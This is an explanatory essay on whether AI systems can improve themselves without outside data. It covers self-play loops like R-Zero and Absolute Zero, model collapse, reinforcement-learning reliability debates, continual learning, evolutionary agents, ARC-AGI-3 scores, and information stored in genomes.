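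Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Only one of the seven had a Lean proof. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported further corrections to manuscripts whose flaws had invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs might contain serious errors.

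A Lean proof removes most of this doubt, though someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. This is fairly easy for the zeta function, because the statement is nine lines long and uses the definition from Lean's standard library. Leech and colleagues also link to an outside replication of the check. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow, was less straightforward. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument.

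Computation is also making it faster to check proofs. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days in September to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that in November the company said the same work now took 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process.

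These results came from computation, but the model had already observed a great deal by learning from human mathematics. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results in an earlier batch from OpenAI used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. An observer with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from those papers, since the axioms already imply whatever is correct in them, but a real system that reads a proof is saved the work of finding one. So the October manuscripts are strong evidence that computing on existing knowledge can produce a lot more knowledge, but they don't show how far a system could get from the axioms alone.

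### What computation cannot settle

Knowledge is *implied* for a given system if its existing rules and data allow only one answer, and *contingent* if they allow more than one. Suppose two possible worlds agree on everything a system has been told and has observed, but differ on some other fact. The system's computations start from the same input in both worlds, so they give the same output, apart from the effects of unrelated random choices. The system therefore can't use that output to tell which world it is in. This is the simplest form of the data processing inequality.

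AlphaZero can work out a strong reply to any opening, but it cannot learn from self-play which opening its next human opponent prefers. The same limit applies to OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company says it has a 1,147-page proof that the theory exists as consistent mathematics, which a committee of five physicists wants to check before releasing it. If the proof is right, its conclusion was already implied by the axioms. Physicists know from experiments that real particles behave as the theory predicts, which the axioms alone do not imply.

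Data can also support an answer without settling it, and it may take computation to see how strongly. Astronomers had measured the unexplained part of Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein calculated that general relativity accounts for it. His calculation turned an old observation into evidence for a new theory. He could also calculate how far starlight should bend near the Sun under the theory, but finding out whether it does required new observations during an eclipse.

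An answer can be implied and still be unobtainable. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, whether it has a whole-number solution. One of the October manuscripts claims the same for solutions in fractions, though its proof depends on two other unconfirmed manuscripts from the same release. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic and a program can list them, some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms.

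A system with limited computing power can also use an observation in place of a calculation. The equations of airflow largely determine the forces on a wing of known shape, but solving them in full detail can take so much computation that engineers test a model in a wind tunnel instead.

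## Self-improvement loops that receive nothing from outside

AlphaZero could improve by playing against itself because the rules of chess determined the result of every game. A language model that writes its own questions often has no such rules, so it may have to judge for itself which of its answers are right. A *closed loop* is a self-improvement process that receives no data or checks from outside once it has started. Several recent papers identify different kinds of limits on what such loops can do, all of which still allow some improvement.

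### How a model can train on its own answers

A method called R-Zero comes close to a closed loop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, describe how it works. It uses two language models, a Questioner and a Solver. In each round, the Questioner writes questions in response to a fixed prompt, and the Solver answers each question several times. The loop treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. If a fraction $\hat p$ of the answers agree with it, the Questioner gets the reward

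$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for near-duplicate questions. When 5 of 8 answers agree, $\hat p$ is 0.625 and the reward is 0.75. When all 8 agree, the question was too easy and the reward is zero. The Solver then practises on questions of middling difficulty, with a reward for giving the most common answer, and the next round begins.

Nobody checks whether the most common answer is right, but the loop can still raise the Solver's score. Suppose every question on a test has two possible answers. The Solver picks the right one 60% of the time on 70% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, so it scores 54%. The majority of nine answers is right 73% of the time for the first group and 27% for the second. If training continues until the Solver always gives its majority answer, it gets the whole first group right and the whole second group wrong, for a score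 of 70%. The score can't go higher because nothing in the loop distinguishes the two groups.

### Where outside information can get in

Few loops described as self-improving are closed in this sense. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed external check, with people auditing the results. The survey uses "closed loop" for any system that works without human review, even if people gave it a reliable checker beforehand.

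A code interpreter is one such checker. It runs a program and returns the output, whatever the model expected. A proof checker does the same for mathematical arguments. Outside information also enters through prompts, because people choose the topics and style of the problems. Documents that the system retrieves can contain facts the model never learned, even if the model only uses them as a source of questions. A person who tests every version of a model against an answer key and keeps the best one also adds information.

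Whether an interpreter counts as outside depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) doesn't count chess self-play or theorem proving with a proof checker as closed, because the rules stay fixed whatever the model predicts. If the rules count as part of the system, then AlphaZero became extremely good at chess in a closed loop. So a proof that closed loops can't improve applies only to loops without an independent standard of success.

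Chen and colleagues find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger when the check is more reliable. It is strongest with formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, and weakest when the model assesses itself.

### Why copying alone does not improve a model

Zenil and colleagues start with the simplest loop, in which each model learns to imitate the previous one. Let $Q$ be the probabilities that the old model gives to its possible outputs and $R$ the new model's probabilities. The new model's average loss on the old model's outputs is

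$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

The first term is the entropy of the old model's outputs, which the new model can't change. The second, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average number of extra bits needed because $R$ differs from $Q$. It is zero only when $R$ and $Q$ are identical, so the best possible new model is an exact copy of the old one. If the old model answers "yes" to some question 70% of the time, the ideal new model does too.

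Now suppose each round mixes in a share $\alpha_t$ of outside data with the correct probabilities $P$:

$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t$$

Every round multiplies the model's remaining error by $1-\alpha_t$. With a constant outside share of 10%, less than a tenth of the error is left after 22 rounds. The error can tend to zero even if the share does too. If the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, a hundredth of the error is left after 99 rounds, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. But if the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. Whether the error disappears in this model depends on whether the shares add up to infinity. Zenil and colleagues present this as a correction to a stricter claim, that the outside share has to stay above some fixed minimum.

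These results show that imitation alone doesn't tend to improve a model. They don't apply to a loop that selects among its outputs, because selection changes what the next model imitates. In the invented example, the majority vote raised the score from 54% to 70% without outside data. Zenil and colleagues allow for this, but argue that an intelligence explosion would also require the system to improve its own standards of judgement. A system that supplies both the answers and the standard for judging them may only become more consistent with itself.

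### What the bound on each round does and does not limit

Wang and colleagues apply the data processing inequality to each round. Let $\theta_t$ be the model's weights after round $t$, and $X$ whatever it is trying to learn about. If the model generates its own training data, and neither the generation nor the training uses any other signal about $X$, then

$$I(\theta_{t+1};X) \le I(\theta_t;X)$$

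So no number of rounds can teach the model contingent facts that its earlier data left open. But if $X$ is the answer to a mathematical problem, both sides are zero, as they were for the best move in chess. The theorem therefore can't explain why a loop that practises mathematics would stop improving.

Wang and colleagues propose a measure called *learnable information gain* to track how a loop uses up the information it has, which they say their bound doesn't describe. After each round, they train a small language model on the questions and answers from that round, then test it on those from the next. The gain is the increase in its average loss. If the small model needs 1.2 bits per token for the old text and 1.5 for the new, the gain is 0.3 bits per token. A gain near zero suggests that the loop has started repeating itself. A high gain is harder to interpret, since random gibberish would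 also be hard to predict and the measure, unlike epiplexity, doesn't separate structure from noise.

In one experiment, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters went through 15 rounds of R-Zero. The gain reached zero in round 3. The table gives the model's results on 500 held-out mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each.

| Round | Average success per attempt | Problems solved at least once | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
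|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

A lack of outside information can't fully explain the decline, because this run checked answers against an answer key and so wasn't a closed loop. The last column suggests that the model was narrowing its range of solutions.

Wang and colleagues also built a loop that checks answers only by majority vote, favours unfamiliar material and stops when the gain stays low for two rounds. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on ten tests from 36.3% to 47.4%. The loop was nearly closed, although the small model that measures novelty had learned from human text. Adding questions from public mathematics collections, without their answers, raised the average to 49.6%, so most of the improvement came without outside questions.

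### Programs that rewrite themselves

A system might also rewrite its own code, including the code that decides what to rewrite. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) studies which tasks such a system could ever learn to perform. Each task is a yes-or-no question with infinitely many cases, such as whether a given number is prime. The system can consult some fixed resources, such as a database.

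Lu proves that if the system always finishes and gives the right answer, then an ordinary program with the same resources could do the task by simulating the system step by step, including every rewrite. Self-revision therefore doesn't make any new tasks computable with those resources. It can't, for example, produce a general procedure for telling which programs run forever.

This limit is far above anything that matters in practice, because the theorem doesn't account for time or memory. Perfect chess is computable, so it lies within the limit even for a system that can only play random moves at first. Lu's example is a system that works out answers slowly and stores them in a table. The range of cases it can answer quickly grows without end, but every answer was already computable. Lu states that the theorem sets no ceiling on practical improvement.

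Another of Lu's results matters more for a system with limited access to a teacher. Suppose the teacher has a secret rule that selects some of three bits and reports whether their sum is odd or even. There are eight possible rules. A learner asks about 110, 101 and 011, and hears "even", "odd", "odd". Two rules still fit, one that adds the first two bits and one that uses only the third. The last answer was useless because the first two already implied it. Asking about 100 instead would have identified the rule. Better thinking can avoid wasted questions like this, but identifying one of eight rules can still take three answers, and Lu proves that a learner can't reduce this worst case by revising itself between questions.

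### Model collapse

Models can get worse when they learn only from their predecessors. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the rare parts of the original data, an effect known as *model collapse*. According to *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), they studied 5 to 10 generations, each trained entirely on the previous one's output.

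Chance alone is enough to cause this. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand of a model's outputs, and the next model learns from a sample of 1,000 words. There is a 37% chance that the word doesn't appear in the sample. A model that simply copies the sample's frequencies will then never produce that word, and neither will its successors. Zenil and colleagues measure the loss with the probability $V$ that two random outputs differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of $N$ outputs, then on average

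$$V_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)V_t$$

With samples of 100 outputs, half of the diversity is gone after 69 generations. If the first sample has 100 outputs and the sample size doubles each generation, about 98% of the diversity survives indefinitely. So in this simple model, collapse isn't inevitable even without real data, but larger samples only preserve what the first model had.

Developers normally mix model-written (*synthetic*) text with real data. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* reports that performance held up when synthetic data made up 10–20% of the mixture for one to three rounds. But errors can build up when there is too little real data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that this happened over successive generations of diffusion models, which are common in image generation, when only a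 tenth of the data was fresh.

Another remedy is to keep all the old data and add each generation's output to it. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) discusses earlier work that used this method to prevent collapse, but shows that, under its own assumptions, accumulating data can't improve the models from one round to the next. Checking the synthetic data may help more, because a check can favour correct outputs over common ones. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) cites evidence that sufficiently effective verification reduces collapse.

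### Absolute Zero and its successors

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop built around a Python interpreter, in which one language model proposes programming tasks and solves them. Each task starts from a program, an input and the output that Python produces from them. The model must predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits some examples and works on others the model hasn't seen. The loop runs each program twice and discards it if the results differ.

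The model's reward for proposing a task is 1 minus its success rate at solving that task, or 0 if it always or never succeeds. A task that it solves in 2 of 8 attempts gives a reward of 0.75. The researchers gave the model one example to start from, a program that returns its input.

They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Its average scores rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, although the loop had trained it only on programming tasks. The mean of the two averages was 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best earlier model of this size and type, which was trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected.

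"Zero data" describes only the practice problems. The Qwen model had already learned from human text and code, and a Python interpreter determined which answers were right. The starting model made a large difference. Code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained about 6, 10 and 13 points. With the same kind of loop and the same interpreter, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3 points, from 16.0% to 19.2%. This suggests much of the improvement depends on what a model learned in pretraining.

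In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran small experiments with the same three kinds of task and estimated the epiplexity of the problems. Stronger models proposed problems with more learnable structure, and tasks that required writing a program had far more than the other two kinds. As the model learning from the problems got larger, the estimate first rose and then fell, which the researchers attribute to larger models memorising the data.

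Over repeated rounds of self-play, the learnable structure fluctuated sharply instead of growing. The model became worse at solving problems, and the problems it proposed became less varied. Liu and colleagues conclude that lasting improvement requires learnable information to keep increasing, and recommend larger models, more computation per problem and outside documents chosen to suit the model's current abilities. The experiments show that a loop failed while its learnable information wasn't rising, but not that a loop with steadily rising information would have kept improving. The researchers also caution that epiplexity can't replace tests of ability, because not all learnable structure is useful.

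### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning, even with an outside checker, gives language models new abilities or makes them more reliable at what they could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, to compare models before and after such training.

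An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved a share of the problems about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version did when each had 128 attempts. To check whether lucky guesses could explain such results, the researchers read the untrained model's solutions to 25 very hard problems from another set. For 24 of them, at least one solution had sound reasoning. Training on a stronger model's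 output, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

Part of the reason is that a model learns nothing about how to succeed from a problem it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems for which it would need a new approach. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes other evidence for latent ability. Untrained models already check their work and backtrack, and starting a Qwen3 model's answer with a word such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from training.

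On the other side, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. After training, the model solved some of them but lost others that it used to solve, so an unchanged or lower total can hide new successes. But failing 256 times doesn't prove that the model couldn't solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and would solve some such problems in another 256 attempts without any training. A further experiment avoids this difficulty. Training the model only on problems it had failed in all of eight attempts raised its pass@256 on difficult tests above the untrained model's.

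*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that training can give a model new abilities. It finds that training on simple subtasks, which a model can sometimes solve, lets it build complex chains of reasoning that it did not produce before. This is plausible because gains in accuracy compound over many steps. If a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 55 million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. The model could already do each step, but it can now solve a whole problem that it would almost never have solved in a realistic number of attempts.

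The evidence on both sides therefore fits one explanation, that training mostly makes existing skills more reliable and that reliable skills combine into new abilities. A closed loop that relies on majority votes could benefit in the same way, but only on steps where the model's most common answer is already right. On other steps, training would make the model give a wrong answer more consistently.

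## Agents that learn from their own experience

An *agent* is a system that takes actions and observes the results. By trying things out, it can sometimes discover that its usual answer is wrong. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that AI systems will soon learn mostly this way. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton helped found the field of reinforcement learning.

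### The case against relying on human data

Silver and Sutton think developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. More text of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because it can't include a theorem nobody has proved or the result of an experiment nobody has run.

Silver and Sutton see a similar limit in rewards that depend on human judgement. If an expert rates a model's suggestions before anyone tries them, a suggestion that is better than the expert realises gets a low rating, and the model learns to avoid it. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure consequences. To improve a cake recipe, for example, the system would use ratings from people who had eaten the cake rather than from an expert who had read the recipe.

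Silver also uses the example of a society that believes the Earth is flat. A language model trained only on that society's writing would say the Earth is flat, and more training on the same writing wouldn't change its answer. To correct the mistake, the model would have to observe the world for itself.

The example is convincing if the society wrote down only its opinions. But if its records also mentioned that the Earth's shadow on the Moon is always round, and that travellers see new stars as they go south, a system could find the mistake from those records alone. A model trained on human text can also know more than any one person, because it draws on the knowledge of millions. The limit applies most strongly to facts that no one has recorded and that the records don't imply.

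An agent can keep adding to its own experience, and that experience can become more demanding as the agent improves. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

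They want to extend this beyond mathematics. A health assistant, for instance, could follow someone's sleep and activity for months and remember what it learned. If the user asked to get fitter, a neural network would turn that goal into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the reward if the user was dissatisfied. The assistant would also have a *world model* that predicts the consequences of its actions, such as how the user's heart rate might change after it recommends a gym.

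Like pass/fail results, these rewards carry few bits. They may also be rare. A language student, for example, may take only a few exams a year. But an agent with a world model can learn from every observation, even without a reward, by comparing its predictions with what happened. This resembles pretraining in that some of the bits are irrelevant, but the agent's actions help determine what data it gets.

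Learning from experience can include learning from people. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that experience includes its owner. Their proposal therefore doesn't require agents to learn without human data.

### Two new companies

Silver's own company, Ineffable Intelligence, has the more ambitious aim. Cooley, the law firm that advised it, describes its mission in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) as creating a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. Huang and Lin, writing for the investor Sequoia Capital in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say there will be no pretraining. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to start the company in London. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, in what Cooley says was Europe's largest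 ever seed round.

The company has since arranged for computing power, which Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports will include Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. It has also hired researchers. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that one of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run its reinforcement learning work. In 2025, Oh was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, and Kahn takes his hiring as a sign that Ineffable will try to automate some of its own research. If that succeeded, a system might improve with less redesign by engineers. So far, none of the announcements describes a system that has learned anything.

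BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, an AI company, to found their own, Oak Lab. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they aim to build a system with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

### The big world hypothesis

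Sutton and Javed want a system that never stops learning because of their *big world hypothesis*. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises this as the claim that, in many decision problems, the environment is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. They expect this to remain true even if computing power keeps growing exponentially.

An agent too small to learn everything may have to keep learning even if the world's rules never change. Suppose a drinks stall has a program that can store only whether hot or cold drinks sell better. Customers prefer cold drinks for half the year and hot drinks for the other half, so any fixed answer is right half the time. A program that updates its answer each day to match the day before is wrong only twice a year, when the preference changes. A larger program with a calendar could learn the seasonal rule once and then stop learning.

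The agent must also choose what to remember. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information. The choice of algorithm may matter too. Javed argued in a 2023 talk, summarised by the Canadian research institute Amii, that methods that work well for networks with more parameters than they need can fail in a big world. He recommended algorithms that learn continually and need little computation.

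*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the hypothesis. It treats the agent as part of its environment, like a pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on an infinite grid, so the environment is always larger than the agent. The agent's goal is to keep making its behaviour more complex while still being able to predict it from past experience. In this setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

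The conclusion that an agent should keep learning depends heavily on its goal. An agent that only has to keep a room at 20 degrees might eventually gain nothing from further learning. The case for continual learning is strongest when the task is broad and the agent can't store a good response to every situation it may meet.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the *platonic representation hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues' 2024 suggestion that AI models' internal representations converge on a shared model of reality as the models improve. If they do, an agent trained in sufficiently varied simulations might work in the real world without further training. The two hypotheses are at least partly compatible. Even if models converged on the same general understanding of doors, an agent would still have to find out whether a particular door is locked today.

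### What goes wrong when networks keep training

Developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it. The model can then use new observations only while they remain in its *context*, the text it can currently read, unless separate software saves them. Changing the weights during use would make learning last longer, but it can damage what the model already knows.

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. Suppose a network predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and both weights are 1. It has learned task A, in which the input (1, 1) should give 2. In task B, the input (1, 0) should give 3. Training on B raises $w_1$ to 3 but doesn't change $w_2$, because the second input is zero. On task A, the network now answers 4 instead of 2.

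The network could have handled both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 would solve them, but nothing in training on B alone required $w_2$ to change. Mixing old examples into the new training, a method called *replay*, can find weights that suit both tasks. Developers can also penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or freeze the old weights and add new ones. But replay needs stored examples, penalties can slow new learning, and added weights take up memory. If the world is much bigger than the agent, some forgetting is unavoidable.

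A network can also become worse at learning, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. In many networks, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Training can shift the weights so far that the total is negative for every input the network receives. Small changes to those weights then make no difference to the output, so training no longer adjusts them. As more units get stuck at zero, the network has fewer left to learn with.

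Sutton helped demonstrate this problem in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. With ordinary training, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear model. Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, preserved networks' ability to learn by regularly giving new random weights to a small share of the least useful units.

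According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton now says the ideas behind this algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The picture experiment supports a narrower claim, because it tested how well the network learned each new task, not how much it remembered of the old ones. Resetting the least useful units should do little harm to old skills, but it doesn't stop training from overwriting the remaining weights.

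Lewandowski and colleagues also found that ordinary deep networks had trouble adapting continually on a task based on their theory. Deep linear networks, which leave out the step that sets negative totals to zero, did better and improved as they got larger. But a linear network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, however many layers it has, so it can't replace ordinary networks on most tasks.

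### Where the first successes come from

Even an agent that never forgets will learn little from rewards it almost never receives. Suppose a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time, and the agent gets a reward only if all 20 are right. An agent choosing at random has a 1 in $10^{20}$ chance of success on each attempt. At a billion attempts per second, its first success would take about 3,200 years on average. Until then, it would learn almost nothing, as the earlier calculation of bits per attempt implies.

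One human demonstration supplies all 20 choices, or about 66 bits. Human data can help even if they don't include this task. If pretraining has taught the agent to make each choice correctly half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

This is the main argument against starting from nothing, and systems that Silver worked on support it. AlphaProof began with human proofs, though it later generated about a thousand times as many. AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating human games. Kahn notes that three of Ineffable's new hires worked on it with Silver. Silver and Sutton also mention that the Chinese company DeepSeek successfully used reinforcement learning to teach a language model to reason, but that model had already been pretrained.

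The argument is weaker when the environment gives signs of progress. If the agent can tell after each choice whether that choice was right, it needs 5.5 tries per choice on average, or 110 for the whole task. AlphaZero had a different advantage, because even random games of chess sometimes end in checkmate. Exploration methods that reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations can also help it find a first success. Whether an agent can learn from nothing therefore depends on the task, and learning is hardest when the agent sees no sign of progress until the end of a long series of actions.

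A simulator can give an agent millions of safe attempts, but people have to build it and decide what it includes. An agent trained on simulated falling apples, like the ones titotal generated, could learn that they accelerate at a constant rate. It couldn't learn how gravity weakens with height, because the code doesn't include that, and by the data processing inequality no amount of practice in the simulator can supply the missing information.

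The agent may still discover things its designers didn't know, as AlphaZero did, but those discoveries hold in reality only where the simulator's rules are accurate enough. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered many simulated tasks without progressing to open-ended problems in the real world. The big world hypothesis suggests why that transition may be hard, since any simulator, like the agent, is far smaller than the world.

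### Evolution without a stated objective

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) at Harvard's Kempner Institute tested what behavior could emerge in a simulated world without human examples or a reward. They filled grid worlds with agents that needed water, energy and a material called biomass. Each agent had a small neural network with 10,000 to 25,000 parameters and no memory. Agents didn't learn during their lives. When one had collected enough resources to reproduce, its offspring received a copy of its network with small random changes to the weights.

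In one world, a beach beside an ocean, agents without a sense of direction wandered onto land and died because they couldn't find their way back to water. Their biomass stayed where they died, so the ocean gradually ran out of it. In a typical run, the population was extinct after about 185,000 steps.

Agents with a compass usually had a different outcome. After about 150,000 steps in a comparable run, some began travelling inland for biomass and returning to the water. They had cleared the beach by 200,000 steps, and the population stayed largely stable until the run ended at 2 million steps. The agents did better on islands, where walking straight east or west always leads back to water, than around lakes, where no such simple rule works.

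Vision helped too. Agents that could see a patch of 7 by 7 squares moved less, ate more and had larger populations than blind ones. They attacked each other relatively rarely, but about 75% of their attacks killed another agent. A compass or an eye provides information the agent can't compute from its other senses, so better computation alone couldn't have replaced either.

World size also mattered. The grids ranged from 64 by 64 squares, with 128 agents at the start, to 1,024 by 1,024, with 32,768. Agents with a compass learned to forage inland in every run on grids of 256 by 256 or larger, while populations in small worlds were more likely to die out before they learned to do so. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, explained that a larger population is less likely to be wiped out early and has more time to recover (quoted in John, 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*).

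A larger population also produces more mutations. If a useful mutation had a one in 10,000 chance of appearing at each birth, 128 births would produce it about 1% of the time and 32,768 births about 96% of the time. In their main comparison, the researchers increased the number of agents along with the area, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from space alone.

These agents learned without human-made data, but people helped them a lot by choosing their senses, the network's layout, the size of the mutations and the list of possible actions, which included eating, attacking and reproducing. The rules for survival also partly served as an objective, since agents that gathered more resources left more offspring. No engineer changed the networks during a run, so the study shows some improvement without redesign, but it doesn't show that such improvement can continue indefinitely.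 Walsman says the aim is to learn what makes particular behaviours emerge, not to produce a new way to engineer AI in the near term.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, measures how efficiently a system learns an environment it hasn't seen before. The system plays a series of simple games without being told the rules or the goal, and has to work them out by acting and watching what changes. People can solve all the games.

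The score depends on how many actions the system needs. Under the rule that the foundation introduced with the test in March 2026, a completed level earns roughly

$$\left(\frac{\text{actions in the human baseline}}{\text{actions the system used}}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 100%, and an unfinished level earns nothing. If the human baseline is 40 actions, a system that uses 80 scores 25%, and one that uses 400 scores 1%. A low total can therefore have different causes. If every level counted equally, a system would score 0.5% by finishing all of them with 14 times as many actions as the baseline, or by matching the baseline on one level in 200 and failing the rest.

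The best score at launch was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September, the latter in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The September figure comes from the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that passes observations to a model and sends its actions back to the game. The standard harness is the same for models from different companies, so the foundation treats results from it as the fair comparison.

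On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% suggests that performance can depend heavily on how a system keeps track of earlier observations, the problem Kumar and colleagues describe for a small agent in a big world. The gap doesn't show progress over time, and the higher score isn't comparable with other models' results on the standard harness.

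These scores are good evidence that language models can now learn some unfamiliar environments by acting in them. But the models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, so the scores don't show that a system can do this without human-made data. They also don't show that a system can do without built-in assumptions, since engineers designed the networks and the harnesses, and people designed the games. The March and September scores come from different models, so the rise reflects what engineers changed between them as well as what each model learned while playing. To test whether a system can improve without being redesigned, researchers would have to follow one system through many new environments without anyone changing its training method or harness.

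## How much information natural selection has gathered

Natural selection has been improving organisms for about four billion years. Mutation changes DNA at random, and the environment provides feedback because organisms with some of the changes leave more descendants than others. The information gained this way builds up in genomes, and biologists can measure it in bits. Early calculations suggested that a species could gain only about one bit per generation. Later work put the limit much higher for species that reproduce sexually, but a genome can still store only a limited amount.

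### Counting bits in a genome

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of units, called bases and written A, C, G and T. If selection has no effect at some position, or *site*, mutation eventually makes all four bases about equally likely there. If organisms survive only with a G at that site, selection keeps the G in place. Specifying one of four bases takes 2 bits, so selection that fixes the bases at $n$ sites stores $2n$ bits.

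Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, extend this count to sites that selection affects only slightly. Let $\varphi(g)$ be the probability of finding genome $g$ after evolution without selection, and $\psi(g)$ its probability with selection. The information in the genome is

$$D = \sum_g \psi(g)\,\log_2 \frac{\psi(g)}{\varphi(g)}$$

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Suppose a site has two possible letters, equally likely by chance, and selection makes one of them 90% likely. The site then stores 0.53 bits. It would store 1 bit if that letter were certain.

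If evolution started again under identical conditions, sites under strong selection would get the same letters as before, and the others would get different ones. A random stretch of DNA therefore contains no information by this measure, although its Kolmogorov complexity is high.

The human genome has about 3 billion sites, so it can store at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Natural selection has probably gathered far less information than that, because it seems to have little or no effect on most of those sites.

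### Haldane's cost of selection

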